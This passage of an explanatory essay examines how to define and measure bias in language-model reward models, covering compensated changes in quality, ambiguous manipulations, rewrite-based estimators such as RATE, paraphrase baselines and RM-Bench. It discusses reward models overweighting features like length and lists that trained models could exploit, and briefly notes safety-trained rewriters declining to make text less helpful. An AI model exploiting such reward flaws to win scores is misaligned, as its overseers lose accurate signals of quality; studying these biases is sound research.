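The ratio v_j / w_j is the reward that the model gives for one point of quality when that point comes from feature j. In the example it is 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for politeness, and this is why they give different results. The result is the same for every choice of compensation only if all the compensating features have the same ratio, λ. In other words, the reward model has to weight them in proportion to their true worth. The bias is then

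v_a − λw_a

which is the attribute's excess weight relative to the other features.

If the reward model were R = 3a + 4b + c, it would satisfy this condition with λ = 1. The reward would end up 1 point higher whether accuracy was lowered by 0.5 or politeness by 2, so the bias towards completeness would be 1. The worked example in the first section gave a single answer for the same reason. It combined everything else of merit into one quantity, C, which the reward model weighted correctly.

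Even when the weights are not proportional, the investigator can still report each ratio. In the original example, the reward model gives 1.5 points of reward for a point of quality from completeness, 1 for a point from accuracy and 0.5 for a point from politeness. These ratios are more useful than a single bias figure because they predict which trade-offs a language model trained on these rewards would learn to make. But the ratios are only relative, so they don't show whether the reward model overvalues completeness or undervalues politeness.

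Triple spaces have w_a = 0, so adding them leaves quality unchanged. No other feature has to be lowered to compensate, and the bias is just v_a. At the other extreme, the attribute is all of quality, so that Q = w_a × a, and there is no other feature to lower. Two answers of equal quality then have the same amount of the attribute, so the direct effect is undefined. A direct effect of zero would instead mean that the comparison was possible and showed no difference in reward.

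Quality may also depend on other features that matter too little to compensate for the attribute. Suppose that on an arithmetic question the right result is worth 10 points and a clear explanation at most 5. Correct answers then have a quality between 10 and 15, and incorrect ones between 0 and 5. These ranges don't overlap, so no correct answer can be compared with an incorrect one of equal quality.

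### Ambiguous manipulations

Philosophers and statisticians have studied this problem in other fields. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use total cholesterol as their main example. It is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which in their example tends to cause heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which tends to prevent it. If a doctor brings a patient's total to "medium", the patient might have high HDL and low LDL, with a 10% chance of heart disease, or low HDL and high LDL, with an 80% chance. The heart disease rate in their invented population works out to about 48%, so the same treatment target can lower or raise the risk.

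They call a manipulation ambiguous when it sets a variable without specifying the values of the underlying variables that make it up. Holding quality at 3 is ambiguous because it doesn't specify how accurate and how polite the answer should be, just as "medium cholesterol" doesn't specify the mix of HDL and LDL.

According to Spirtes and Scheines, an investigator asked what medium cholesterol does could report the whole range of effects, put probabilities on the different mixes, or reply "can't tell". Reporting a single number, such as 10%, would be misleading unless the investigator added that other ways of reaching the same total might have quite different effects. Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial would produce this misleading kind of answer, because its results would not show that they depended on how the doctors had changed the cholesterol.

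A reward model experiment could mislead in the same way. Suppose one team asks a language model to make answers more complete without making them better, and the model usually offsets the added completeness by introducing small errors. Another team's model usually offsets it by removing pleasantries. With the invented weights above, the first team would measure a bias of 1 and the second a bias of 2. Their estimates would still differ even if each team repeated its experiment thousands of times and got a very precise result.

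In a second version of the cholesterol example, only the total matters for heart disease. Both mixes then give a 30% risk, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. They note that this holds only for the particular probabilities that make the two mixes equally risky. The corresponding condition for a reward model is that the compensating features have the same ratio of reward to quality. Such proportional weights would be a similar coincidence. Training pushes a reward model towards them if annotators judge well, but there is no reason to expect it to reach them exactly.

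Changing the attribute can also be ambiguous. Reber and colleagues compare an instruction to make a response more helpful with one that also asks for "additional relevant information or clarification". The two instructions produce different rewrites, so they change different attributes, even though both are called helpfulness. Citing the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who has written about ill-defined interventions, they accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable in causal inference. They advise writing the instruction as precisely as possible, reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until the intended attribute changes. This clarifies what the investigator did to A, but not how to hold quality fixed. Their method doesn't require holding quality fixed, because it tries to hold the other features fixed instead.

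### Parts and causes

A deeper objection is that drawing a causal arrow from the attribute to quality misdescribes how they are related. In *Making Things Happen*, the philosopher James Woodward argued that each equation in a causal model should represent a distinct mechanism, and that it should be possible in principle to change each mechanism independently, a property called modularity. Philosophers have also debated a related requirement, independent fixability, under which any value of one variable can occur with any value of the others. Some think a causal model shouldn't contain variables that violate this requirement, while Woodward argued in 2015 that his theory can handle them under certain conditions. Completeness and quality violate independent fixability when the other features are fixed, because an answer with those features and a given completeness can have only one level of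 quality.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use modularity to criticise causal definitions of discrimination. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments with more applicants per place. In Pearl's diagram, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. To find the direct effect, one imagines everyone applying to the same department and changes only the applicant's sex.

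In their view, this treats sex as a trait that exists independently and causes people to choose certain departments. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a particular society. For instance, the association of mathematics with men helps make up the social category, so an investigator who removes that association changes the category whose effect they wanted to measure.

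They introduce the argument with an example from religion. Suppose someone wants to know the effect of being Catholic on some outcome, apart from any effect of going to Mass or believing in the resurrection. It isn't clear what "Catholic" would mean without those beliefs and practices. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays, a modular diagram would imply that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged. They argue that causes come before their effects, whereas the parts of a thing make it what it is at the same moment. Having two hydrogen atoms is part of being a water molecule, not an earlier event that causes it, and removing one of the atoms leaves a hydroxide ion.

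Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an experimenter can often make the change for an individual, for example by describing a job candidate as a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and seeing what an employer decides. They object to calling any difference in the decision an effect of Catholicism with papal infallibility removed. Similarly, anyone can add three missing steps to an answer, insert two errors and score the result. The dispute is over whether the change in score measures a bias towards completeness or the weight the reward model gives missing steps relative to errors. The compensated-change calculation suggests the latter.

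In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger defends experiments on discrimination in a way that avoids part of this problem. Many of these experiments leave race unchanged and change a signal through which race influences the outcome, which is easy to describe in a causal model. What counts as a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative questions, but in an earlier version of the paper, *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* (2021), Weinberger argues that investigators can take those questions into account and still use counterfactual tests.

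For a reward model, a signal might be the word "probably" or the bullet at the start of a line. An investigator can insert either one without claiming to have changed how well calibrated or well organised the answer is, so the intervention is precise. But it doesn't show whether the reward should have changed, since "probably" is a useful warning in some answers and a distraction in others.

Unlike sex and religion, quality is a standard that developers choose for the reward to track, so they can say what it consists of. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a social category rather than what causes it, and people would have to argue about what belongs in them. For a reward model, the equivalent of such a diagram is a list of the features that make an answer good.

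### When the data lack equal-quality answers

Even if two features can vary separately, they may rarely do so in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give completeness and conciseness as an example. A complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so few answers are both complete and concise. Their theory requires every combination of the underlying features to have some chance of appearing, a condition they call latent positivity. If two features are perfectly correlated, nobody can use the data to separate their effects.

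They tested what happens as the correlation rises, using UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose answers are scored from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to choose the better answer in each pair. They then trained reward models on these choices without giving the models the two scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the scores were correlated.

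| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on new pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly fell, so an ordinary test would have shown little wrong with any of these models. The problem appeared when truthfulness and instruction-following conflicted. Across UltraFeedback, the correlation between them is 0.63.

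A small calculation shows why the models had trouble. Suppose one answer beats another by 2 points on both features. Its lead is 2 whether the weights are one quarter and three quarters, one half each, or any other weights that add up to 1. Pairs like this therefore contain no information about how to trade one feature against the other. A compensated change depends entirely on that trade-off, so a reward model trained mostly on such pairs can easily have a bias that no one would notice in similar data.

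Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the difficulty in their experiment is statistical, because every correlation was below 1 and enough data would have solved the problem. They recommend collecting pairs made by deliberately varying one feature. If quality consists entirely of helpfulness, neither more data nor better pairs can help, because answers that differ in helpfulness but not in quality are impossible rather than just rare.

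### Splitting the attribute

One response is to divide a mixed attribute into a part that affects quality and a part that doesn't. Length seems a good candidate, since extra words can be either information or padding. An investigator could then measure bias as the effect of padding alone and treat higher reward for added information as correct.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried a division of this kind in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, which studied language models acting as judges. The judge was a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results describe a model several generations old. They assumed that an answer's quality is proportional to the sum of its "desirability" and its "information mass". Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. They measured information mass by conditional entropy,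 a statistical measure of how much information a text contains given the prompt.

They asked GPT-4 to answer the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, both normally and with various added instructions about how to answer. The judge then compared each altered answer with the normal one. In one condition, they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled the length without adding information. The judge preferred this version less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, although their measured information mass was similar to that of the normal answers. When the researchers asked for detailed or concise answers instead, the judge preferred detailed answers to normal ones and normal ones to concise ones. They concluded that length affects the judge's preferences mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

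The pasted answers show that this judge didn't simply reward every extra word, but they don't rule out a direct effect of length. A text that repeats itself three times is worse than the original, as Hu and colleagues say when they blame its poor consistency. The judge could have given a bonus for length that was smaller than the penalty for repetition, like the hidden bonus for padding in the previous sections.

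By the entropy measure, the unrelated details contained about as much information as the normal answer, but they didn't help the reader. "Information" is therefore a mixed attribute too, and one would have to divide it into relevant and irrelevant information. Relevance in turn depends on what the reader already knows. Each division makes the question more precise but can leave a smaller version of the same problem.

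The study also scored concise, normal and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. Averaged over the ten models, the scores were 1.156 for concise answers, 3.231 for normal ones and 4.090 for detailed ones, but these averages mean little because the models use different scales. Hu and colleagues describe the pattern as length bias in the reward models. But they also say that the detailed answers contain more information and that information is part of quality. The scores therefore measure a total effect, which includes the effect of better quality, and an unbiased reward model could produce the same order.

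### Deciding relevance prompt by prompt

Another response is to ask whether the attribute matters for a particular prompt. Reber and colleagues note that a recipe can help answer a question about cooking but not one about history. If an attribute is irrelevant to a prompt, its worth for that prompt is zero, and the investigator can use the simple definition that works for triple spaces. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* relies on a similar division of attributes into causal and spurious.

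This works well for clear cases. Most replies to "How are you?" shouldn't contain a numbered list, so a reward model that prefers one there is clearly biased. But investigators have to label every prompt, and people may disagree about the labels. The method also misses bias on prompts where the attribute matters. For example, a list can improve a repair guide slightly but raise its reward a lot, and labeling the attribute "relevant" would exempt the guide from the test.

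Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a case in which conciseness matters on every prompt, but by different amounts. Answers can be too concise or not concise enough, and the best level is higher for a summary than for a piece of creative writing. In their formula, the reward depends on the squared distance from the best level. As an invented example, suppose quality is the negative of that squared distance, and the best level of conciseness is 8 for summaries and 5 for stories. Raising conciseness from 5 to 6 improves a summary's quality by 5 points, from −9 to −4, and lowers a story's by 1 point. Raising the summary's conciseness from 6 to 7 adds only 3 more points.

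The value of making an answer more concise therefore depends on the prompt and on how concise the answer already is. Labeling the attribute "relevant" or "irrelevant" can't capture this. One would need to know how concise the answer should be, which again raises the question of how much weight the attribute deserves.

A bias measured on prompts where the attribute is irrelevant might help predict the bias on prompts where it matters, but only by extrapolation. If a reward model adds half a point for a list on every kind of prompt where lists are useless, it may also add an undeserved half-point for lists in repair guides. But it could instead have learned to reward lists correctly in guides and wrongly applied the same reward elsewhere, in which case the half-point would be a bias only on the other prompts.

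### Comparing the model's weights with people's

Since bias is excess weight, an investigator could estimate how much weight people give to an attribute and subtract it from the reward model's weight. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt a measure that could be used for this, the average marginal component effect. It is the probability that people prefer an answer with a given feature to one without it when all other features are the same, averaged over combinations of those features. The investigator could calculate the same quantity from the reward model's choices and compare the two. The investigator has to choose how much each combination counts, and a different choice can change the average.

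Hu and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of this kind. They asked both people and the GPT-4 judge to compare altered answers with AlpacaEval's normal ones. A second test, which they call AdapAlpaca, compared the altered answers with reference answers of about the same length.

| Altered answers | Opponents | Human win rate | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal answers | 10.81% | 15.96% |
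| Detailed | Normal answers | 61.61% | 65.83% |
| Concise | Answers of similar length | 29.56% | 28.44% |
| Detailed | Answers of similar length | 56.02% | 55.36% |

Detailed answers did 50.8 percentage points better than concise ones against the normal answers when people judged, and 49.9 points better when GPT-4 judged. If GPT-4 had favored detail much more than people did, its gap should have been larger. With opponents of similar length, the gaps were 26.5 and 26.9 points. By the standard of human judgment, GPT-4 gave detail about the right weight. This is better evidence than the pasted-text test that GPT-4 had little excess length bias on these answers, but it covers only one old judge and doesn't directly test the ten reward models.

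Comparing a reward model's weights with human weights can miss bias, because people can also give an attribute too much weight, like the annotators who approved of flattery in the previous section. If the reward model R = 3a + 4b + c learned its weights from annotators who also use 3, 4 and 1, its excess weight relative to theirs is zero, although its bias towards completeness is 1. A difference from human weights shows that the reward model departs from the annotators' judgment, but it takes a separate argument to show that their judgment was right.

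*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* has this difficulty in its definitions. It defines quality as whatever the annotator perceives it to be, and adds that annotators prefer answers of higher quality. With GPT-4 as the annotator, anything GPT-4 prefers is part of quality by definition, so GPT-4 couldn't be biased. The human win rates are useful because they are based on a different standard.

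### Fixing quality with a written rubric

The last response is to write down what quality is. The true reward in the UltraFeedback experiment does this with a two-criterion rubric, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. This makes a compensated change easy to calculate. Raising truthfulness by 3 points and lowering instruction-following by 1 leaves quality the same, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. If a reward model's score rises after this edit, the model overweights truthfulness relative to the rubric. The choice of how to compensate is also unambiguous, because the rubric has only one other criterion.

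The ambiguity returns with a third criterion. A rubric that weights completeness, accuracy and politeness at 2, 4 and 1 determines how good every answer is, but an investigator who makes an answer more complete can still bring its quality back to the original level by lowering either accuracy or politeness. The rubric would also have to specify how to compensate for the added completeness to yield a single number for its effect on reward. Developers could choose one feature as the yardstick, such as accuracy, and report how far it can fall per unit gained in each other feature without changing the reward, compared with how far it can fall without changing the rubric score.

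The result also depends on the weights that a developer chooses for the rubric. Suppose a reward model follows the one-quarter, three-quarters formula perfectly. A developer who thinks the two criteria matter equally would hold quality fixed by raising truthfulness by 1 and lowering instruction-following by 1. The reward would fall by half a point, so this developer would find a bias against truthfulness, even though the model is unbiased under the first rubric. A causal experiment can't settle which developer is right, because they disagree about what a good answer is.

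Rubrics also leave out some useful qualities, and a reward model that credits one of them will appear biased towards it because the rubric gives that quality no value. A person or language model still has to score each answer on each criterion. If the grader gives longer answers higher marks for truthfulness than they deserve, two answers with equal totals may not be equally good, and the measure of quality will itself have a length bias.

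## Experiments that rewrite an answer to change one attribute

An investigator can change one attribute of an answer and score both versions without measuring quality, but the editing is hard. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews by hand is impractical, so researchers use a language model, which also makes changes they didn't request. It corrects spelling, tidies formatting and substitutes words it uses often, and any of these changes can affect the reward.

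Reber and colleagues designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites every answer twice to remove the effect of these off-target changes.

### Rewriting there and back

RATE has four steps:

1. Label the original answer as having the attribute (A = 1) or lacking it (A = 0).
2. Ask a language model to flip the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to rewrite the result so that the attribute returns to its original value.
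4. Score the two rewrites, and subtract the reward of the one without the attribute from the reward of the one with it.

RATE compares the rewards of two texts that a language model wrote, and doesn't use the original's reward. A single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, so it often compares a person's prose with a language model's.

In an invented example, the original answer has a reward of 2, and having the attribute adds 0.5 to an answer's reward. The first time the language model rewrites an answer to change the attribute, it also fixes typos, which adds 0.3.

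| | Original lacks the attribute | Original has the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 2 |
| First rewrite | 2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.8 | 2 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 |
| Second rewrite | 2.8 − 0.5 = 2.3 | 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 |
| Single-rewrite estimate | 2.8 − 2 = 0.8 | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 |
| Double-rewrite estimate | 2.8 − 2.3 = 0.5 | 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5 |

The single-rewrite estimate is too high in one direction and too low in the other. If a share p of the answers have the attribute, the average estimate over all answers is 0.8 − 0.6p, which is correct only when p is one half. A study with a balanced dataset could therefore get the right average by luck, even though its estimates would be wrong both for answers with the attribute and for those without it.

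Something similar happened with a film review in the study. The attribute was whether the review began with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. The original review began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. The first rewrite began with "Picture", corrected the spelling and scored 0.096. The second went back to "Imagine", kept the correct spelling and scored 0.095. The estimated effect of starting this review with a vowel is therefore −0.032 by the single-rewrite method and −0.001 by the double-rewrite method.

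### The estimators and the assumptions behind them

Let Re(y, a) be the language model's rewrite of answer y with the attribute set to a. In the dataset, n₁ answers have the attribute and n₀ lack it. The formulas omit the prompt, which stays the same throughout.

For answers that have the attribute:

τ₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))]

For answers that lack it:

τ₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))]

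For all answers:

τ = (n₁τ₁ + n₀τ₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

The first two estimate what are known in causal inference as the effects on the treated and on the untreated. One line of the paper's proof writes the effect on the untreated as an average over answers with the attribute, which appears to be a misprint. The standard definition, as in EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, averages over the untreated group, which here is the answers without the attribute. The estimator for τ₀ and a later step of the proof both use that group, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

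The theorem divides an answer into the attribute A, features F that rewriting leaves alone, and features ξ that rewriting replaces, such as word choice and grammar. It makes two assumptions:

1. Every rewrite sets A to the requested value, keeps F, and draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whichever way the attribute is changing.
2. The reward has the form R = g(A, F) + h(ξ), so the replaced features add to the reward without interacting with the rest.

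Under these assumptions, RATE is unbiased and converges to the true effect as the number of answers grows. A rewrite without the attribute has an expected reward of g(0, F) + E[h(ξ)], and a rewrite with it has g(1, F) + E[h(ξ)]. The difference is g(1, F) − g(0, F), the attribute's effect on the original answer. The h(ξ) terms cancel on average but not for each answer, because the two rewrites differ in word choice.

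Under the second assumption, the attribute can still interact with features in F. For example, if topic belongs to F, a list can increase the reward more in a repair guide than in a condolence letter. The theorem also does not require rewriting to shift the rewards of both groups of originals by the same amount, because the originals' rewards drop out.

The first assumption fails if the language model adds a polite opening that raises the reward by 0.2 whenever it adds the attribute, and deletes that opening whenever it removes the attribute. In the invented example, both columns would then give a double-rewrite estimate of 0.7 instead of the correct 0.5. The two estimates would match even though both are wrong, so a match doesn't show that the assumption holds.

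The second assumption fails if the attribute adds 0.5 to the reward of an answer full of typos but only 0.1 to the reward of a clean one. Both rewrites are clean, so RATE gives 0.1 even if every original has typos. That would be the wrong effect for the originals, but it might be more useful to a developer, because the answers a language model writes during training probably look more like the rewrites than like forum posts.

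### Tests with a known effect, and results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues used a 2024 version of GPT-4o to rewrite texts, changing attributes including sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness. Rewriting 25,000 IMDB film reviews and then rewriting the results cost about $60. Other texts came from ELI5, a collection of long answers to people's questions, and from HelpSteer and HH-RLHF, two datasets built for training language models.

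Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model's scores, so for one test the researchers instead used a sentiment classifier that scores how positive a film review is. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that length has almost no effect on its scores. They built eleven versions of the dataset, each with roughly 9,150 reviews. In the first, half the positive reviews and half the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short.

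A perfect classifier would give positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, so length would have no effect on its scores. Yet the naive estimate, the average gap between long and short reviews, would be 0 in the first version, 0.5 in the version where 75% of positive reviews and 25% of negative ones are long, and 1 in the last. For the actual classifier, the naive estimate also became large as the correlation grew, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

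A second test used ArmoRM, a real reward model, and made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity in HelpSteer. The naive estimate changed as the correlation increased, but RATE's stayed stable. This is weaker evidence because a stable estimate can still be wrong.

Both tests also concern a problem that a single good rewrite might solve. They vary the correlation between two attributes of the originals, but not how much the rewriter changes by accident. Half the reviews were long in every version of the IMDB dataset, and in that case the single-rewrite errors in the invented example cancel.

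For real reward models, the naive and double-rewrite estimates often differed substantially. The naive method overstated the effect of length on FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, so earlier reports of its length bias may have been partly due to correlations in the data. The developers of another model, OffsetBias, tried to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX. By RATE's estimates, they corrected the length bias but also produced a model that penalises complexity. ArmoRM showed little effect of length and no penalty for complexity. All three models are now old, and the results are useful mainly as a demonstration of the method.

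Whether the second rewrite is worth doing depends on how much rewriting alone changes the reward. The paper includes eight randomly chosen ELI5 answers, with ArmoRM's scores for each original and both of its rewrites. The estimates below are based on those scores and are in thousandths of a reward point.

| Subject of the answer | Original | Effect of length, single rewrite | Effect of length, double rewrite |
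|---|---|---|---|
| First-person shooter games | Short | 37.9 | 7.3 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 39.7 | 10.3 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 7.6 | −7.5 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | Short | 16.8 | −8.7 |
| Gravity | Long | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| The website Digg | Long | 23.8 | −3.4 |
| Industrialisation and communism | Short | 21.9 | 7.5 |
| Dropping a nuclear bomb on a hurricane | Long | 0.9 | 5.4 |
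| Average | | 18.8 | 2.0 |

All the single-rewrite estimates are positive, while three of the double-rewrite estimates are negative. Eight answers are too few to measure the effect of length, but Reber and colleagues report that the two methods also gave drastically different estimates on the full dataset, and that they saw similar gaps for other attributes and datasets. Rewriting the four short originals to be long and then short again raised the reward by 0.025 on average, although this was not meant to change their length overall. That increase is about six times the double-rewrite estimate for the same answers.

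### When rewriting back doesn't undo the change

The same printed samples contain cases where the assumptions fail, and some of them matter a lot for how one reads the results.

One HH-RLHF answer listed what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" provide. To make the sentiment negative, the rewriter changed this to "unable to". The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. RATE counts the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as an effect of sentiment. But the negative version also appears to be false, and a good reward model should penalise that. Accuracy changes with the direction of the rewrite, as the polite opening did in the invented example, so the second rewrite can't cancel its effect. This answer contributes about a third of the total sentiment effect in the ten HH-RLHF samples.

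Some text has no clear sentiment to flip. The second rewrite turned a question about whether clothes should be "always the same size" into one about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". In other cases the attribute didn't change. The opening of one review went from "Up until the last 20 minutes" to "Until the last 20 minutes", which still starts with a vowel. An estimate from such a pair reflects the effect of the instruction, not the attribute.

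Rewriting fails in a different way for helpfulness, because the language model can't restore information that the first rewrite removed. A helpful HelpSteer answer about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. Its unhelpful rewrite began "There are pills and talking" and scored 0.047. When asked to make that rewrite helpful again, the language model instead asked for more details about the pills, and this response scored 0.040. The double-rewrite estimate for this answer is therefore slightly negative, which would suggest that helpfulness lowers the reward.

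Seven of the eight printed HelpSteer answers were originally helpful. Across those seven, the estimated effect of helpfulness averages 0.038 with a single rewrite and almost exactly zero with a double rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate is more likely to be near zero because several of the second rewrites weren't helpful than because ArmoRM ignores helpfulness. One of the seven answers didn't change in either rewrite, and Reber and colleagues warn that language models with safety training are reluctant to make text less helpful. The sample is tiny, but the problem is general. Rewriting back works for surface attributes and is much less reliable for attributes that depend on an answer's content.

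*RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for explaining reward models' preferences, tries to prevent bad edits. It first checks whether the feature applies to the answer, which might catch cases like the question about clothes, and then points the rewriter to the relevant part of the text. In a test on 50 pairs of answers, GPT-5-mini, which was also the rewriter, and a second language model each graded the edits from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and leaving the rest alone. Because a single grade combines failure to change the feature with unwanted changes elsewhere, it can't show which of RATE's assumptions a rewriter breaks.

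### Comparing an edit with an ordinary paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) criticise this whole family of experiments. They changed the patient's gender in 919 questions from a medical exam and found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Most or all of the 14.9% could therefore be a reaction to any change in wording, rather than evidence of gender bias. They studied prompts given to language models, but the same problem applies to answers given to reward models.

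Their explanation is that nobody can edit an attribute directly. An editor has to change words, which also changes other things about the text, so they call the edit a compound treatment. They therefore make a second set of edits that preserve the meaning and change about the same share of the text, then test whether the targeted edits have a larger effect. When they applied this method to an earlier study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from language models, only 5 of 120 tests reached statistical significance. The method can detect real effects, since it did find a clear gender bias on a task in which models guess people's occupations from short biographies.

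This criticism applies most directly to measures that ignore the direction of a change. Suppose the wording of an edit alone raises the reward by 0.2 on half the answers and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half. The average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 0.2. *DynaCF* (2026), which uses rewrites in training, measures sensitivity by the absolute change in the reward margin between two answers, so it would count this noise as sensitivity. RATE averages signed differences, so random effects of wording cancel in a large sample.

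However, a paraphrase baseline wouldn't have revealed the problem in the criminal justice example. A faithful paraphrase doesn't make a true statement false, so the comparison would correctly show that the sentiment edit had an unusually large effect, but the investigator would still have to find out why. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests measure an average effect of the particular texts used, not of the underlying attribute.

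Some studies rewrite both answers in a preference pair. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a language model removes a superficial feature from the better answer and adds it to the worse one, and the researchers check whether a judge still prefers the better answer. Both answers then carry the rewriter's style, which should remove some of the difference that rewriting only one would create. But removing a feature can have different side effects from adding it, and the researchers don't rewrite the answers a second time to reverse the edits.

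### What the instruction asks for

The wording of the rewriter's instruction can change even the sign of the measured effect. Suppose a reward model follows R = Q + 0.2L, where Q is true quality and L is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If the instruction asks for relevant details and these add a point of quality, the measured effect of length is 1.2. If it asks for more words without more information and the padding lowers quality by half a point, the measured effect is −0.3. Neither result equals the direct effect of length, which is 0.2 in both cases.

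RATE treats every attribute as either present or absent, which can hide how much an edit changed it. One ELI5 answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching had about 70 words. The first rewrite lengthened it to almost 120, and the second shortened that version to 56. The original and the second rewrite both count as short, but the single-rewrite comparison covers a difference of about 50 words and the double-rewrite comparison covers about 60. Researchers whose rewriters lengthen answers by different amounts could therefore report different effects for the same reward model.

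Other templates explicitly ask for a change in quality. One in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) is a prompt for a language model to make an answer "better in terms of" an attribute, or to make another answer worse. It follows *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024), in which Jiang, Bewley and colleagues aimed to explain individual comparisons. The template also includes the question and the scores of both answers, so the language model can look for anything likely to move the score. This is useful for finding weaknesses but makes it harder to say that the attribute caused the score to change.

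Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer without giving it the prompt. This probably does little harm for sentiment or length, but they acknowledge that it could be a problem for helpfulness, because what counts as helpful depends on the question. When an HH-RLHF answer was a question, the model often answered it, so the researchers had to add an instruction not to.

### Other attributes fixed, but not quality

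Even a perfect rewrite holds only the other attributes fixed, so quality can still change. RATE therefore estimates the attribute's total effect on reward, which is k + b in the earlier notation. An investigator needs to know k, the quality that the attribute adds, to find the bias b.

For some attributes k is close to zero. If developers want a reward model to score film reviews by how well they are written, a favourable review should score no higher than an equally well-written hostile one, and any effect of sentiment is a bias. For helpfulness k is large by design, so a result near zero would be alarming. Complexity lies in between. RATE found that OffsetBias penalises complexity, which is a fault if the complex versions are just as good but may be right if the rewriter mostly replaced plain words with pompous ones. In a HelpSteer answer about Kamures Kadın, for example, the rewriter changed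 "married" to "entered into matrimony".

Holding every other attribute fixed can be impossible. A rewriter that has to add a worked example without changing the length, for instance, must cut something else. If it cuts padding, quality rises by more than the example is worth, and if it cuts a needed step, quality may fall. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* instead defines the ideal counterfactual as a text in which the attribute changes along with everything it causes, which in this case would include the length. The paper calls such texts intractable to produce and approximates them with rewrites that make minimal other changes. A more skilful rewriter wouldn't make these rewrites match the ideal, because they try to exclude the effects the attribute has through other features, which the ideal includes.

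Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgements to help determine whether an effect is a bias. They used the RATE protocol to produce pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as two answers of roughly equal length, one with more jargon. They report how often a preference model favours the altered answer, which they call skew, and how often its choice disagrees with the majority of human judges, which they call miscalibration. Unlike skew alone, miscalibration can distinguish an undeserved preference for jargon from a justified preference for a more precise technical answer, to the extent that the human majority is right about which answer is better.

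## Experiments that hold correctness fixed

For some questions, researchers can check whether an answer is correct without asking anyone to rate its quality. They can use the answer key for a maths problem, the tests for a program, or the correct option for a multiple-choice question. Using correctness as a proxy for true quality, they can then change how a right or wrong answer is presented and treat any effect on the reward as bias.

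Most researchers compare a correct answer with an incorrect one and check whether a change in presentation changes which one the reward model scores higher. This assumes only that correctness matters more than any difference in presentation, so a reward model that prefers the incorrect answer has made a mistake, however well that answer reads. Comparing two correct answers that differ in presentation measures bias only if they are also equally clear, complete and so on.

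### How RM-Bench combines correctness and style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, built a benchmark of this kind from prompts about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. Earlier benchmarks often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues took both answers from GPT-4o wherever they could. For maths and code, they sampled it repeatedly and kept one answer that passed the automatic check and one that failed. For general knowledge, they got it to insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked the results. In the safety prompts, the "correct" answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming. (An uncensored model wrote the harmful answers.)

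Each answer comes in three styles. GPT-4o's usual style is detailed, with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite each answer as detailed plain text, and then as a short summary. Three correct and three incorrect versions give nine comparisons per prompt, which they group into three scores:

| Score | Style of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Easy | More elaborate than the incorrect answer's |
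| Normal | The same as the incorrect answer's |
| Hard | Plainer than the incorrect answer's |

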